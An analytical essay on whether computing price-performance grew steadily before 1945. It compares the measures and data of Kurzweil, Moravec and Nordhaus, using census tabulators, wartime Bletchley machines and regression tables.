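The census machines also have an industrial link to Bletchley. The British Tabulating Machine Company, which held the British licence for Hollerith's patents, built the Bombes at its Letchworth factory under its chief engineer, Harold Keen. Jackson, in *Bombe Numbers*, counts 211 of them, and another 145 in the United States. Smith (2014), in *How I learned to stop worrying and love the Bombe*, names the National Cash Register Company as the American manufacturer. IBM also had a part in the Mark I, so makers of ordinary office equipment built several of the best-known calculating machines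 of the war.

Robinson also reused existing kinds of parts, including standard telephone relays. According to the 1945 history, it was better to build a machine from standard parts than from special ones, even if the machine was more complicated, because standard parts were easier to get and more likely to work. Wartime engineers did build on earlier work, as Kurzweil's list suggests.

A firm can use the same parts for decades without its machines improving at any particular rate, as the Mark I's addition time shows. With the Bombes, as with the office adding machines, much of the growth came from making more of them. Their number rose from one to 211 in about five years, doubling every eight months.

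These machines also had no market price. The government was the only customer, and Churchill gave Flowers top priority for whatever he needed. Post Office staff worked more than 70 hours a week for many months. An accountant could presumably work out what a Colossus cost, but the figure would be a poor guide to what a business could have bought for the same money in 1944.

Smith argues that Bletchley mechanized Enigma work only when crises forced it to, and that some of its staff resisted. If so, the pace of these years reflects the emergency as much as any long-running trend. But Flowers had begun working with tubes for telephone exchanges long before the war, and without the war engineers might well still have put thousands of them into one calculating machine, some years later.

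Secrecy then limited what other firms could copy. Most of the Bombes were scrapped after the war, and the public learned of Bletchley's machines only in the 1970s. But after Bletchley, Newman set up a computing laboratory at Manchester, where the first electronic computer to store its own program ran on June 21, 1948. The British Tabulating Machine Company was building its own computer by the 1950s.

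### Does the mistake matter?

Kurzweil could correct his sentence by replacing "Robinson" with "Bombe". Turing designed the Bombe, relays controlled it, and it helped to break Enigma. The correction would not change the order of his five technologies or his doubling times, which come from the machines on his chart.

The repaired example would still be poor evidence. Carter points out that the Bombe was not a computer and did no numerical calculation, so it has no obvious number of calculations per second. Robinson did count, but it did one specialized job for one customer. The Z3 or one of the Bell calculators would be a better example for Kurzweil, since they did the kind of arithmetic that his chart is supposed to measure.

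The correct dates further weaken the idea of separate relay and tube stages. Robinson and Colossus began work within a year of each other, and Bletchley was still running three Robinsons beside its ten Colossi in May 1945. The Mark I appeared after Colossus, and Bell's largest relay calculator after ENIAC. Relays and tubes were in use at the same time, sometimes in the same machine. A chart with one dot per machine could show a steep rise in these years or none at all, depending on the machines chosen.

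## How can such different machines be placed on one scale?

Putting a census tabulator, a relay calculator and a laptop on the same chart requires a unit of work that all three can do and a way of stating what that work costs. Kurzweil, Moravec and Nordhaus chose differently. Nordhaus estimates that even the best machines before the Second World War were only ten to a hundred times as fast as a person with a pencil. A tenfold disagreement about one of these machines can therefore create most of the apparent growth or remove it, though it would hardly matter for an electronic computer.

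Kurzweil's unit is the simplest. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he converted the time each machine needed for one addition into additions per second, then divided by the machine's price. The unit doesn't account for multiplication, memory or the length of the numbers.

### A person with a pencil

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus uses hand calculation as the baseline and sets it equal to one. By his rough test, anyone who can add two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds and multiply them in 80 seconds has one unit of computer power. A machine rated 20 does the work of twenty such people.

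The power of a simple machine depends on the skill of its operator. Nordhaus describes a 1946 contest in Tokyo between a champion abacus user from the Japanese postal ministry and the US Army's most expert operator of an electric calculator in Japan. The abacus champion added fifty numbers in an average of 75 seconds, against 120 for the calculator operator, and won four of the five events. Nordhaus calculates that an abacus had about 4.5 units of power when used by a champion, and 1.1 when used by someone who had just passed the lowest Japanese licensing grade.

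### Moravec's formula

To combine addition and multiplication in one figure, Nordhaus uses a formula that Moravec devised:

Computer power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length/2] ÷ [(7 × addition time + multiplication time)/8]

The bottom half is the average time per operation, assuming seven additions for every multiplication. A person working by hand takes 7 seconds to add and 80 to multiply, so the average is (7 × 7 + 80)/8, or 16.1 seconds. Konrad Zuse's Z3, the relay calculator of 1941, takes 0.8 seconds to add and 3 to multiply, so its average is (7 × 0.8 + 3)/8, or 1.08 seconds. The Z3 was therefore 15 times as fast as a person.

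The top half measures how much information each operation produces, in bits. Nordhaus (2001) explains in *The Progress of Computing* that an outcome carries more information the more surprising it is. If a machine could have ended up in any of 1,024 equally likely states, finding out which one gives ten bits. A machine with a longer word length (the number of bits in the numbers it normally handles) and a larger memory has more possible states, so it produces more bits per operation.

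| | By hand | Zuse Z3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per operation | 16.1 seconds | 1.08 seconds |
| Word length | 16.6 bits (five digits) | 22 bits |
| Memory | 3.3 bits (one digit) | 1,408 bits (64 numbers) |
| Top half of the formula | 16.0 | 27.5 |
| Rating | 1.0 | 26 |

Memory and word length therefore raise the Z3's advantage over hand calculation from 15-fold to 26-fold. Part of that increase depends on Nordhaus's debatable assumption that hand calculation has a memory of 3.3 bits, which is one decimal digit, presumably the one a person carries in the head. But a sheet of paper holds many more digits. If the paper counted as a memory as large as the Z3's, hand calculation would rate 1.5, and the Z3's advantage would fall to 17-fold.

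Errors in timing matter more. Kurzweil lists 0.3 seconds for an addition on the Z3. *Computer performance by orders of magnitude*, a reference list, gives 1.2 additions a second, which matches the usual figure of about 0.8 seconds each. Using Kurzweil's time would raise the Z3's rating from 26 to 43.

The memory term grows slowly, since doubling the memory adds only one bit. A typical computer of the 1990s had about 500 million bits of fast memory. With 32-bit words, the top half of its formula comes to 51, roughly three times the figure for a person, while the time per operation had fallen by a factor of billions. Speed therefore accounts for almost all of the growth over the full century, but in the first forty years a factor of two or three from the top half is a large part of the total.

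The census tabulator doesn't fit the formula well. Nordhaus's 2001 draft put its word length at 288 bits, because it read all 288 positions on a card at once. With a memory of one word, that makes the numerator 158. But each of the tabulator's dials could count only to 9,999, which takes about 13 bits, and a 13-bit word makes the numerator 16. The choice of word length therefore changes the machine's rating about tenfold, at the same speed. The draft also used an earlier version of the formula, with the full word length instead of half of it, which would widen the gap to thirteenfold.

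Many early machines could not multiply, so Nordhaus assumes that their operators multiplied by repeated addition. To multiply by 324, for instance, an operator adds the number four times, shifts it one column and adds it twice, then shifts it again and adds it three times. A five-digit multiplier takes about 22 additions on average. The Burroughs adding machine was six times as fast as a clerk at adding, so it needed about 1.2 seconds for an addition and 26 for a multiplication. Its average time per operation was 4.3 seconds, which made it less than four times as fast as a person overall.

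Machines that can multiply have a greater advantage when the numbers are longer. According to the same reference list, a person needs about 500 seconds to multiply two ten-digit numbers on paper, while an electromechanical desk calculator of the 1940s needed ten, making it about fifty times as fast. This may partly explain why Moravec (1998), in *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, wrote that calculators had become a thousand times as fast as manual methods by 1940, though a fiftyfold gain is much smaller than that.

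### Linking one test to the next

Addition speed is a poor measure of a modern computer, and a tabulator could not run a chess program, so Nordhaus uses different tests for different periods and links them together. For machines up to about 1944, he uses addition time. For machines from the war until around 1975, he uses a formula by Kenneth Knight, an analyst at the RAND Corporation. He also uses instruction rates, usually in millions of instructions per second (MIPS), for computers from 1944 to the 1980s. For later computers, he uses benchmarks, which time a computer on tasks such as compressing files, playing chess and simulating the weather.

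Machines rated on more than one scale provide the links. By convention, the VAX 11/780, a computer of the late 1970s, is rated at exactly one MIPS, and Nordhaus puts it at about 150 million times hand calculation. A later computer that does ten times as well as the VAX on a newer test is therefore rated at 1.5 billion times hand calculation, even though nobody has compared it directly with a clerk.

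Knight's formula combined about thirty characteristics of each system, for 225 computers in one paper and 63 in another, according to The Shape of Code's *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers* (2016). It counts the time for getting data in and results out, which would be useful for earlier machines. Addition time leaves out input, yet punching the cards took most of the time in the 1889 census test.

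Small errors could build up along such a chain, so Nordhaus checked the two ends against each other. A colleague, Ray Fair, had a personal computer do a trillion additions in 315 seconds and 100 billion multiplications in 60 seconds. Moravec's formula then put the computer at 470 billion times the power of hand calculation, and the linked index put it at 410 billion. The two results differ by only 15 percent over a range of eleven powers of ten. However, the check covers only arithmetic and gives little evidence about any particular machine in between.

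Modern benchmarks can disagree by more than that within a year. Nordhaus and his assistant Eric Weese compared the results of two commercial tests on 30 computers from 1998 and 1999. Performance for the money improved by 38 percent a year on one test and 24 percent on the other. Nordhaus asked the testers why the results differed and got no explanation.

His change of method around 1944 can't have caused the takeoff in growth that he finds at the same time. He compared his index with a measure based only on addition time for machines from 1900 to 1978, and the two grew at nearly the same rate.

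### What a calculation costs

Kurzweil and Moravec both measure how much computing $1,000 buys, while Nordhaus measures what it costs to run a machine for an hour. He charges 10 percent of the purchase price a year for interest, after inflation, and another 10 percent for depreciation, then spreads the total over 2,000 hours of use. A $1,000 machine therefore costs $200 a year, or ten cents an hour, before he adds operating costs.

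When a machine needs a full-time operator, the operator's wage can be most of the total cost. According to the Early Office Museum, a Burroughs calculator cost $150 in 1912, which is 1.5 cents an hour by Nordhaus's method. The clerk in the Burroughs company's 1909 comparison earned eight dollars a week, or 20 cents an hour for a 40-hour week. The next table compares two machines, each with its own clerk: a hand-cranked one at the Burroughs price and an imaginary motor-driven one that costs twenty times as much and works five times as fast.

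| | Hand-cranked | Motor-driven |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $150 | $3,000 |
| Additions per hour | 1,800 | 9,000 |
| Machine cost per hour | 1.5 cents | 30 cents |
| Clerk's wage per hour | 20 cents | 20 cents |
| Additions per second for $1,000 of machine | 3.3 | 0.8 |
| Additions per cent of total cost | 84 | 180 |

On purchase price alone, the hand-cranked machine is four times as good, but adding the clerk's wage makes the motor-driven machine more than twice as good. A business would care about the second comparison, since it had to pay the clerk either way.

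Wages also limit how much a cheaper machine could help. If the hand-cranked machine were free, the cost of an addition would fall by only 7 percent, yet just halving its price would double its rating on Kurzweil's scale. During the decades when every machine had an operator, his method could therefore show rapid progress that users would scarcely have noticed. It could also fail to count real progress, such as a feeding mechanism that let one clerk look after several machines.

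Rented tabulators are also hard to price. Kurzweil lists a price of $9,000 for a 1908 Hollerith tabulator, which equals nine years' rent at the 1900 census rate. Knight avoided this problem by recording how many seconds of computer time a dollar would rent. That works well for the 1950s and 1960s, when renting was usual.

The costs then have to be adjusted for inflation. Kurzweil uses consumer prices, which turn $9,000 in 1908 into $154,000 in 1998. Nordhaus uses both a general price index and wages. At 20 cents an hour, $9,000 would have bought 45,000 hours of a clerk's time, or more than 22 years of work. Wages are the better measure for a business deciding whether to buy a machine or hire people. Nordhaus adds that a general price index partly includes the price of computers, so some of the change in computer prices appears in both the cost and the index used to adjust it.

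Wages have risen faster than prices, so the cost of computing has fallen more in hours of work than in constant dollars. From 1850 to 2006 it fell 73 trillion-fold in hours and 7 trillion-fold in dollars, a tenfold gap that amounts to about 1.5 percentage points a year. At that rate, the two measures would diverge less than twofold over forty years, so the choice between them matters less for the early period than the choice of machines.

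### Which machines to plot

Jurvetson plots only the best machine of each period. In *The Moore's Law Update for 128 Years* he describes the machines he leaves out as "thousands of invisible dots below the line", including everything from Intel in the past fifteen years. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, a statistical study of long-run data, also keeps only the best performance at each date. Nordhaus uses the median machine in each period when he compares periods.

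A line through record-holders can never go down, because it leaves out any machine worse than the last record-holder. It may also rise faster than the typical machine improves if manufacturers introduce more models over time, since the best of two hundred models is likely to be further ahead of the average than the best of two. Competition may narrow that gap. Moravec noticed that his points lay closer together in the 1990s, probably because poor machines disappeared from the market sooner.

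Kurzweil's list of 49 machines mixes record-setting machines with more typical ones. The 1966 IBM 360 Model 75 gave only 50 calculations per second per $1,000, while the smaller 1965 DEC PDP-8 gave 1,800. The mid-1960s part of the chart would look quite different if it included only one of them, but the many machines around them would keep the trend clear.

There are far fewer machines to choose from before the war, and the famous ones were unusual. Columbia University Computing History reports that IBM was renting out 10,000 tabulators by the end of 1943, but the last tabulator Kurzweil plots dates from 1919. For 1939 to 1943 he plots the Z2, the first Bell relay calculator, the Z3 and Colossus, none of which an ordinary business could buy.

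The cost of building an experimental machine is not the same as the price it would have sold for. That cost includes all of the design work, but it may also be low because an underpaid inventor used secondhand parts. Kurzweil gives the Bell calculator and the Z3 the same addition time, but prices the Bell at $20,000 and the Z3 at $6,500. The Z3 therefore gets three times the rating, entirely because two very different organizations spent different amounts on building one machine each.

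Single-purpose machines are also hard to place. Nordhaus compares the census tabulator to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion but couldn't have won a game of tic-tac-toe. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, estimates that a general-purpose machine may need ten times the resources of one specialized for a task. The gap was much wider in Deep Blue, whose chess chips worked like a computer of 3 million MIPS while its general-purpose part reached only a thousand. Kurzweil rates both Colossus and ENIAC at 5,000 calculations a second, which treats Colossus reading a character as equal to ENIAC adding two numbers.

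### Where the early points come from

Kurzweil's chart has five mechanical machines, three relay machines, eleven with vacuum tubes, twelve with transistors and eighteen with integrated circuits. Although he traces the trend to the 1890 census, the 1890 tabulator is not among them. These are the eight machines before Colossus, with his figures:

| Machine | Time for one addition | Price when new | Calculations per second per $1,000 (1998 dollars) |
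|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical Engine, "1900" | 9 seconds | $1,000,000 | 0.000006 |
| Hollerith tabulator, 1908 | 50 seconds | $9,000 | 0.00013 |
| Monroe calculator, 1911 | 30 seconds | $35,000 | 0.00006 |
| IBM tabulator, 1919 | 5 seconds | $20,000 | 0.0011 |
| National Ellis 3000, 1928 | 10 seconds | $15,000 | 0.0007 |
| Zuse Z2, 1939 | 1 second | $10,000 | 0.009 |
| Bell calculator Model 1, 1940 | 0.3 seconds | $20,000 | 0.014 |
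| Zuse Z3, 1941 | 0.3 seconds | $6,500 | 0.046 |

Four of the five mechanical machines are slower at addition than Nordhaus's person with a pencil, who needs 7 seconds. Adding longer numbers would take a person longer, but hardly 50 seconds, and businesses would not have paid thousands of dollars for machines that slowed their clerks down.

Moravec's chart is larger, with 150 computers from 1900 to 1997. Students in a computer architecture class at New York University supplied the data for 1987 to 1994. Kurzweil names Moravec's book and data file among his sources for two later charts, *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm* and *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century*, so those charts are not fully separate confirmations of the trend in Moravec's.

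AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) traces much of Nordhaus's 2001 data to Moravec, as well as most of a collection by Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee that later studies extended. AI Impacts recommends checking Moravec's figures because so many people rely on them. An error in his figure for one early machine could appear in several charts and be mistaken for independent agreement.

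By 2001, Nordhaus had verified 10 of the 18 machines from before 1943. For the 2007 paper, he and Weese gathered performance data on 32 technologies from before 1940, but he considered both price and performance reasonably reliable for only 12. Estimates for the same machine differed by up to a factor of three, and he warns of large errors in all the estimates from before 1945.

### Tuomi's objections

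The researcher Ilkka Tuomi challenged Kurzweil's data in 2003. He had also complained in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* that people were applying Moore's law "far beyond the validity of the original assumptions made by Moore". Two of his objections to the data concern the Analytical Engine, which nobody built, and the price of the IBM 7090, a transistor computer of 1959.

Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine in the 1830s and worked on it until he died in 1871. Kurzweil dates it to 1900 because he estimates that its mechanical technology had become feasible by then. But according to Brader's *A Chronology of Digital Computing Machines (to 1952)*, one of Kurzweil's listed sources, a committee decided in 1879 that the engine could not be finished without Babbage. Its date, speed and million-dollar price on the chart are therefore all guesses.

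Kurzweil replied that removing two points leaves the trend intact, and for the century as a whole he is right. The average doubling time up to the last machine on the chart, a personal computer of 1998, is 2.2 years when measured from the Analytical Engine and 2.3 years when measured from the 1908 tabulator. The IBM 7090 matters even less because many other machines are near it on the chart, and a threefold error in its price would move its dot by less than 4 percent of the chart's height.

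The early years need a separate test because they don't include the IBM 7090, and because the Analytical Engine is both the first point and the lowest, which gives it more influence on the slope than a point in the middle. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the eight machines' values in the table gives a doubling time of 3.8 years. Without the Analytical Engine it is 4.1 years, so Kurzweil's reply holds here too. Removing the engine has a larger effect on the five mechanical machines alone, raising their doubling time from 4.0 to 5.7 years.

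The figures for some of the real machines are a bigger problem. Kurzweil's price for the Monroe desk calculator works out at $576,000 in 1998 dollars. The Monroe could do more than the $150 Burroughs, but a price 233 times as high is hard to believe. The most likely explanation seems to be two extra zeros, which would make the true price $350.

Kurzweil's times for the tabulators are also far too long, since the early automatic machines needed only 0.4 seconds a card. He could perhaps defend his 50 seconds for the 1908 tabulator as including the time to punch a card, since a clerk who punched 500 cards in a seven-hour day took about that long for each. But then his 5 seconds for the 1919 tabulator must exclude punching, and part of the growth between the two comes only from a change in what he counted.

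| Machines before Colossus | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| All eight, with Kurzweil's figures | 3.8 years |
| Without the Analytical Engine | 4.1 years |
| Also with the Monroe at $350 | 6.5 years |
| Also with both tabulators at 0.4 seconds | 44 years |

Using 0.8 seconds for the Z3 as well would remove nearly all the remaining growth. These corrections are rough, and seven machines are too few to establish a growth rate, so neither 44 years nor 3.8 years is a reliable measurement. But the early slope on Kurzweil's chart depends on a few figures that are probably wrong, and Tuomi's two points are not the most important of them.

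The missing 1890 tabulator's place on Kurzweil's scale can also be estimated. It rented for about $1,030 a year. Nordhaus's method takes annual rent as 20 percent of a machine's value, which would make the tabulator worth about $5,000. That is about $88,000 in 1998 dollars by Kurzweil's conversion for 1908, when prices were similar to those in 1890. At the test speed of 0.53 cards a second, the tabulator would rate 0.006 calculations per second per $1,000. That is a thousand times the rating of the Analytical Engine and about two-thirds that of the Z2, which Zuse built half a century later. The comparison overstates the tabulator's power because Kurzweil's scale treats every addition as equal, and the tabulator could only increase a count by one at a time.

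## Was the improvement steady between 1890 and 1945?

On that rough estimate, the Z2 of 1939 did only one and a half times as much calculation for the money as the census tabulator of 1890. The curve Kurzweil fitted to his set of machines implies a gain of about 23,000-fold over the same 49 years. One pair of machines isn't enough to tell which figure is more accurate. Moravec and Nordhaus have also estimated how fast computing improved before the war, and their estimates differ from each other by nearly as much.

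### Three accounts

Kurzweil's curve is a formula for how much calculation $1,000 buys in a given year:

Calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

For 1900, the exponent is 6 − 11, or −5, so $1,000 buys 0.00001 calculations per second. For 1940, 3.4^0.4 is 1.63, the exponent is about −1.2, and $1,000 buys 0.06, a 6,200-fold gain in forty years. The doubling time keeps shortening, from 4.1 years in 1900 to 2.2 years in 1950. It averages 2.8 years between 1910 and 1950, so "every three years" is a fair summary of the curve. Kurzweil reprinted the formula in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005).

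Moravec also thinks that growth sped up around the war. He estimates that steady improvements in mechanical and electromechanical calculators made calculation a thousand times as fast as manual methods between 1900 and 1940, a doubling every four years. He estimates that the pace then quickened with the first electronic computers, to a doubling every two years, for a millionfold gain between 1940 and 1980.

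Short accounts tend to leave out this change of pace. The heading of Moravec's own chart gives a thousandfold rise every 20 years, and more recently every 10, which omits the slower first forty years. *Moores Law over 125 Years* (2023), a blog post about Kurzweil's chart, describes the computing power that $1,000 buys as doubling every two years through all the changes of technology. At that rate, it would have grown a millionfold between 1900 and 1940, a hundred times more than even Kurzweil's three-year doubling would give.

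Nordhaus rates the early machines much lower. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, he puts the best machines before the Second World War at between ten and a hundred times the speed of hand calculation. Even if all of that gain had come after 1900, speed would have doubled only every 6 to 12 years, and some of it came earlier, because adding machines were already in use in the 1880s.

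### Nordhaus's regression

Nordhaus also estimated how quickly the cost of computing fell. He fitted a line to the natural logarithm of each machine's cost per unit of computing, in 2006 dollars, against the date. The line's slope is the logarithmic growth rate. He allowed the slope to change in 1945 and every ten years after that, up to 1995, because an ordinary regression would give a single slope for the whole period.

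He did this by adding a variable for each of those dates. The 1945 variable is zero for every machine up to 1945 and then counts the years since, so it is 5 for a machine of 1950. Its coefficient is the change in slope at 1945. The fitted line can bend at each date but can't jump, so a sudden drop in costs in the mid-1940s would appear as several years of steep decline.

Nordhaus estimated from 235 observations that the cost of computing fell by 0.6 percent a year before 1945, with a standard error of 1.0 percentage point. The 95 percent range, about two standard errors either side, runs from a fall of 2.6 percent a year to a rise of 1.4 percent, so zero is well inside it. Over forty years, a 2.6 percent annual fall would cut the cost to roughly a third, while a 1.4 percent annual rise would increase it by about 70 percent.

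The slope of the cost trend changed by 44.5 percentage points in 1945, with a standard error of 6.5. Over the next ten years, the cost of computing fell by about 45 percent a year in logarithmic terms. Kurzweil's three-year doubling time would require a fall of 23 percent a year before the war, more than twenty standard errors from Nordhaus's estimate.

Nordhaus chose the dates for the bends in advance, so this regression can't show that growth changed in 1945 rather than a few years earlier. To date the change, he used a Chow test, which checks whether the coefficients differ before and after a given date. The most likely date for the break was 1944, but the neighbouring years fit almost as well.

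In a draft of March 2002, which covered 187 devices instead of the final 253, Nordhaus had put the break at 1940. The exact year matters for the relay machines, which date from 1939 to 1944 in his data. Most of them fall in the period of fast growth if the break came in 1940, but they fall in the slow period if it came in 1944. Nobody can tell from his data which year is right, so "the early to mid-1940s" is about as precise as the date can be.

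The next table converts each account into a total gain over forty years.

| Account | What it measures | Gain in 40 years | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 1910–1950 | Speed per dollar | 10,000-fold | 3 years |
| Kurzweil's formula, 1900–1940 | Speed per dollar | 6,200-fold | 3.2 years |
| Moravec, 1900–1940 | Speed compared with hand calculation | 1,000-fold | 4 years |
| Nordhaus, best pre-war machines | Speed compared with hand calculation | 10- to 100-fold | 6 to 12 years |
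| Nordhaus, regression before 1945 | Computing per dollar, including operating costs | 1.3-fold | 115 years |

The accounts agree much more closely about the years after the war. Moravec's millionfold gain from 1940 to 1980 equals 35 percent a year, and Nordhaus estimates that costs fell by 37 percent a year from 1945 to 1980. Kurzweil's two-year doubling time for 1950 to 1966 also equals 35 percent a year.

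### Faster machines at higher prices

The regression covers only cost. Nordhaus also gives the median speed and cost for each period, and these show that speed began to rise rapidly well before computing became cheap.

| Period | Speed (hand calculation = 1) | Cost of a fixed amount of computing (2006 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 1 | $458 |
| Late 19th century | 6.5 | $146 |
| 1900–1939 | 18 | $92 |
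| 1940–1949 | 1,670 | $26 |
| 1950–1959 | 118,000 | $0.76 (corrected) |

The largest gain before 1940 came from the first machines, which were more than six times as fast as a clerk with a pencil and cut the cost by two-thirds. After that, progress was slow. Between the late nineteenth century and the period from 1900 to 1939, the median speed rose by 2.4 percent a year and the median cost fell by 1.1 percent a year. Nordhaus puts the average gain up to 1940 at around 3 percent a year and thinks this was probably close to the average for the whole economy.

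Between 1900–1939 and the 1940s, the median speed rose 94-fold, or 19 percent a year, but the median cost per computation fell only 3.6-fold, or 5.3 percent a year. The typical machine of the 1940s must therefore have cost roughly 26 times as much to run for an hour. The figure is only rough because the machine with the median speed need not be the one with the median cost. But it is consistent with the 2002 draft, where Nordhaus notes that the price of a machine rose sharply in the 1940s as engineers built the first giant computers.

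Computing speed increased dramatically in the 1940s, but typical costs changed only modestly until the 1950s. The 1940s machines were a huge advance for an army that needed firing tables quickly, but they did much less for an insurance company with a fixed budget.

The published table gives a different cost for the 1950s, 7.64E+01, or $76.40, which would mean that the price of computing had tripled since the 1940s. This is almost certainly a misprint for 7.64E−01, or 76 cents. In a second table, Nordhaus reports that the cost fell by 38.9 percent a year between the two decades. His speed figures imply that the typical machines of the two decades were nine years apart, and nine years at that rate would reduce the 1940s cost of $25.70 to about 77 cents. The corrected figure also gives the right rate of decline from the 1950s to the 1960s.

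The 2002 draft gives even less support for steady growth. In it, Nordhaus compares representative machines from around 1900 with others from around 1940. Speed had not quite doubled, and the cost of a unit of computing had risen by 23 percent after inflation. But wages had risen faster than prices, so the hours of work needed to pay for that unit had fallen by about 40 percent.

The draft does contain one sign of real progress. Electromechanical machines seem to have been about ten times as good as purely mechanical ones, but a business could make that gain only once, when it switched.

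### Can anyone trust the early figures?

All of this depends on poor data. Nordhaus trusted his figures for only 12 of the 32 technologies from before 1940, and estimates for the same machine could differ threefold. He called the pre-war data "extremely crude" in 2002 and "relatively crude" in 2007.

If he rated every machine around 1900 three times too high and every machine around 1940 three times too low, the true gain would be nine times his 1.3-fold, or about 11-fold over forty years. That is growth of 6 percent a year, or a doubling every 11 years. Errors of this size could hide real progress, though far less than Kurzweil's 10,000-fold gain.

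All the errors are unlikely to line up in that way, but the published standard error of 1.0 is still probably too small. Nordhaus observes in the draft that machines differed greatly in price-performance a century ago and hardly at all by the 1990s. An ordinary regression assumes the same amount of scatter throughout, so the many consistent post-war machines make the pre-war slope look more certain than it is.

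In a separate, more cautious calculation, twelve machines are spread evenly over forty years and each rating is typically wrong by a factor of three. The standard error of the slope is then about 2.5 percentage points, so growth of up to 5 or 6 percent a year would be compatible with the data. Kurzweil's 23 percent would still be nine standard errors away.

AI Impacts noticed that the cost axis on a chart in Nordhaus's 2001 draft seems to be wrong by about seven orders of magnitude compared with Moravec's scale. An error that multiplies every machine's cost by the same amount moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope, so it doesn't affect the growth rate. The growth rate is distorted only when errors affect early machines differently from later ones.

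### Why do the accounts differ so much?

Kurzweil finds a 10,000-fold gain and Nordhaus a 1.3-fold gain. Both measure computing power per dollar, so the gap can't be explained by confusing speed with cost. The results differ partly because Kurzweil's forty years end in 1950, after growth had sped up. Nordhaus's rates, applied to 1910 to 1950, give 35 years of almost no growth and then five years at 45 percent a year, for a total gain of about 12-fold. Kurzweil's figure is still nearly 900 times as large.

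The choice between the best machine and the typical one could account for some of the rest. Before the war, the best machines were up to 100 times as fast as hand calculation and the median machine was 18 times as fast, so the best were up to almost six times as fast as the median. This gap raises the growth rate only if it widened over time, so it accounts for a factor of six at most.

Operating costs could matter more. Nordhaus includes the operator's wages, which were often most of the total cost, and Kurzweil doesn't. If machine prices had collapsed between 1910 and 1940, Kurzweil's method would show the whole fall, but Nordhaus's would show very little of it. However, the few surviving records of tabulator rents and prices show no sign of a collapse.

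Dropping the Analytical Engine and correcting the entries for the Monroe calculator and the two tabulators lengthened the doubling time for Kurzweil's early machines from about four years to 44. So most of the gap between his results and Nordhaus's probably comes from a few doubtful numbers, and little from any difference in principle.

Moravec measures his thousandfold gain from hand calculation. The median machine of the late nineteenth century was already 6.5 times as fast as a clerk. If the typical machine in 1900 was too, his figure implies that machines themselves became about 150 times as fast, doubling in speed every five and a half years.

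Even a thousandfold improvement looks too high. By Moravec's own formula, the Z3 of 1941 rated only about 26 times hand calculation. To reach 1,000 times with the same memory and word length, it would have had to average about 0.03 seconds per operation, but it took more than a second. No relay calculator came close to that speed. Either the thousandfold figure is an overestimate, or it includes the first electronic machines.

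### A break or smooth acceleration?

Growth could have been slower before the war without a break in 1944, because it might have been speeding up throughout, as in Kurzweil's formula. Béla Nagy and colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute examined this possibility in their 2011 study, *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*. They used six long series on storing, sending and processing information, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. The series on calculation begin with mechanical calculators and end with integrated circuits.

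They fitted a family of curves in which a parameter, λ, controls how the doubling time changes. If λ is zero, the doubling time is constant and growth is exponential. If λ is negative, the doubling time shrinks every year by 0.693 times the size of λ. For example, if λ is −0.03, a doubling time of four years in 1900 would shrink to two years by 1996.

Their method also accounted for the tendency of machines built close together in time to lie on the same side of the trend. Ordinary regression treats every machine as independent evidence, which overstates the certainty of the result. Even with this adjustment, λ was clearly negative in all six series, so growth at one constant rate did not fit.

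If the doubling time shrank by the same amount every year, it would eventually reach zero and performance would become infinite. Nagy and colleagues point out that this is physically impossible, so this pattern of growth would have to end before then. They also found that the projected date of infinite performance was too uncertain to be meaningful.

They then tried Kurzweil's double exponential and a pair of exponentials joined at a break, with one constant growth rate before it, another after it, and the year of the break estimated from the data. They scored each curve on how closely it fit, with a penalty for each extra parameter, since a curve with more parameters can always get closer to the points.

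The curve with a break scored better than the smooth λ curve on five of the six series. Kurzweil's double exponential scored worse than the λ curve on four. But the differences were too small to show which curve was best, and only the plain exponential could be ruled out.

Nagy and colleagues are wary of reading much into a break. They say that, unlike Nordhaus, they don't take the breaks in their curves to be fundamental technological revolutions, and they ask why there should not be a third trend if there are already two. They also repeat Jurvetson's warning that people can tell any story by choosing where to cut the data. His warning is a good objection to a break picked by eye, but Nordhaus used a statistical test to find his.

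Their data are also badly suited to this question, because they keep only machines that beat every earlier one. If price-performance had stood still for thirty years, their series would have hardly any points in those years, and a smooth curve could cross the gap and still fit the data. Nordhaus also keeps the machines that failed to improve on earlier ones, and these would reveal a standstill.

Kurzweil's formula can be compared with Nordhaus's regression period by period. The rates below are logarithmic and show how fast price-performance grew each year.

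| Period | Kurzweil's formula | Nordhaus's regression |
|---|---|---|
| 1900–1945 | 23% | 0.6% |
| 1945–1955 | 31% | 45% |
| 1955–1965 | 35% | 43% |
| 1965–1975 | 40% | 36% |
| 1975–1985 | 45% | 22% |
| 1985–1995 | 51% | 74% |

For the 45 years before 1945, Kurzweil's figures show a 26,000-fold improvement and Nordhaus's show a 1.3-fold improvement. Their totals for the next fifty years are much closer, at 600 million-fold and 3.5 billion-fold. Nordhaus's growth rates fall after the war until the mid-1980s, for reasons he could not work out, and then more than triple.

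This favours a break, at least if Nordhaus's early figures are roughly right. A smooth curve could go from almost no growth before the war to 45 percent a year just after it only by bending very sharply in the 1940s, and such a curve would differ little from a break. To defend gradual acceleration, someone would have to show that Nordhaus is wrong about the early machines. Better data on the prices and speeds of a few dozen ordinary office machines from 1900 to 1940 would probably settle the question.

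Fitting another curve to Kurzweil's chart would not help settle whether the improvement was steady. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), a forum post, defends a single accelerating trend from 1900 to 2023, and its author says they would not want to bet against a curve that has held for 123 years. But the author fitted the curve by eye to Kurzweil's, so any errors in his figures for the early machines affect it too. One commenter also asked whether there was a theoretical reason to choose a double exponential.

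### The chart that starts in 1939

Kurzweil no longer plots the disputed decades. At a live event for the film Transcendent Man, he showed a graph going back to the 1890 census, but in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) he plots the best price-performance achieved from 1939 to 2023. He also starts from 1939 in a talk transcribed by The Singju Post and in his interview with Science Friday.

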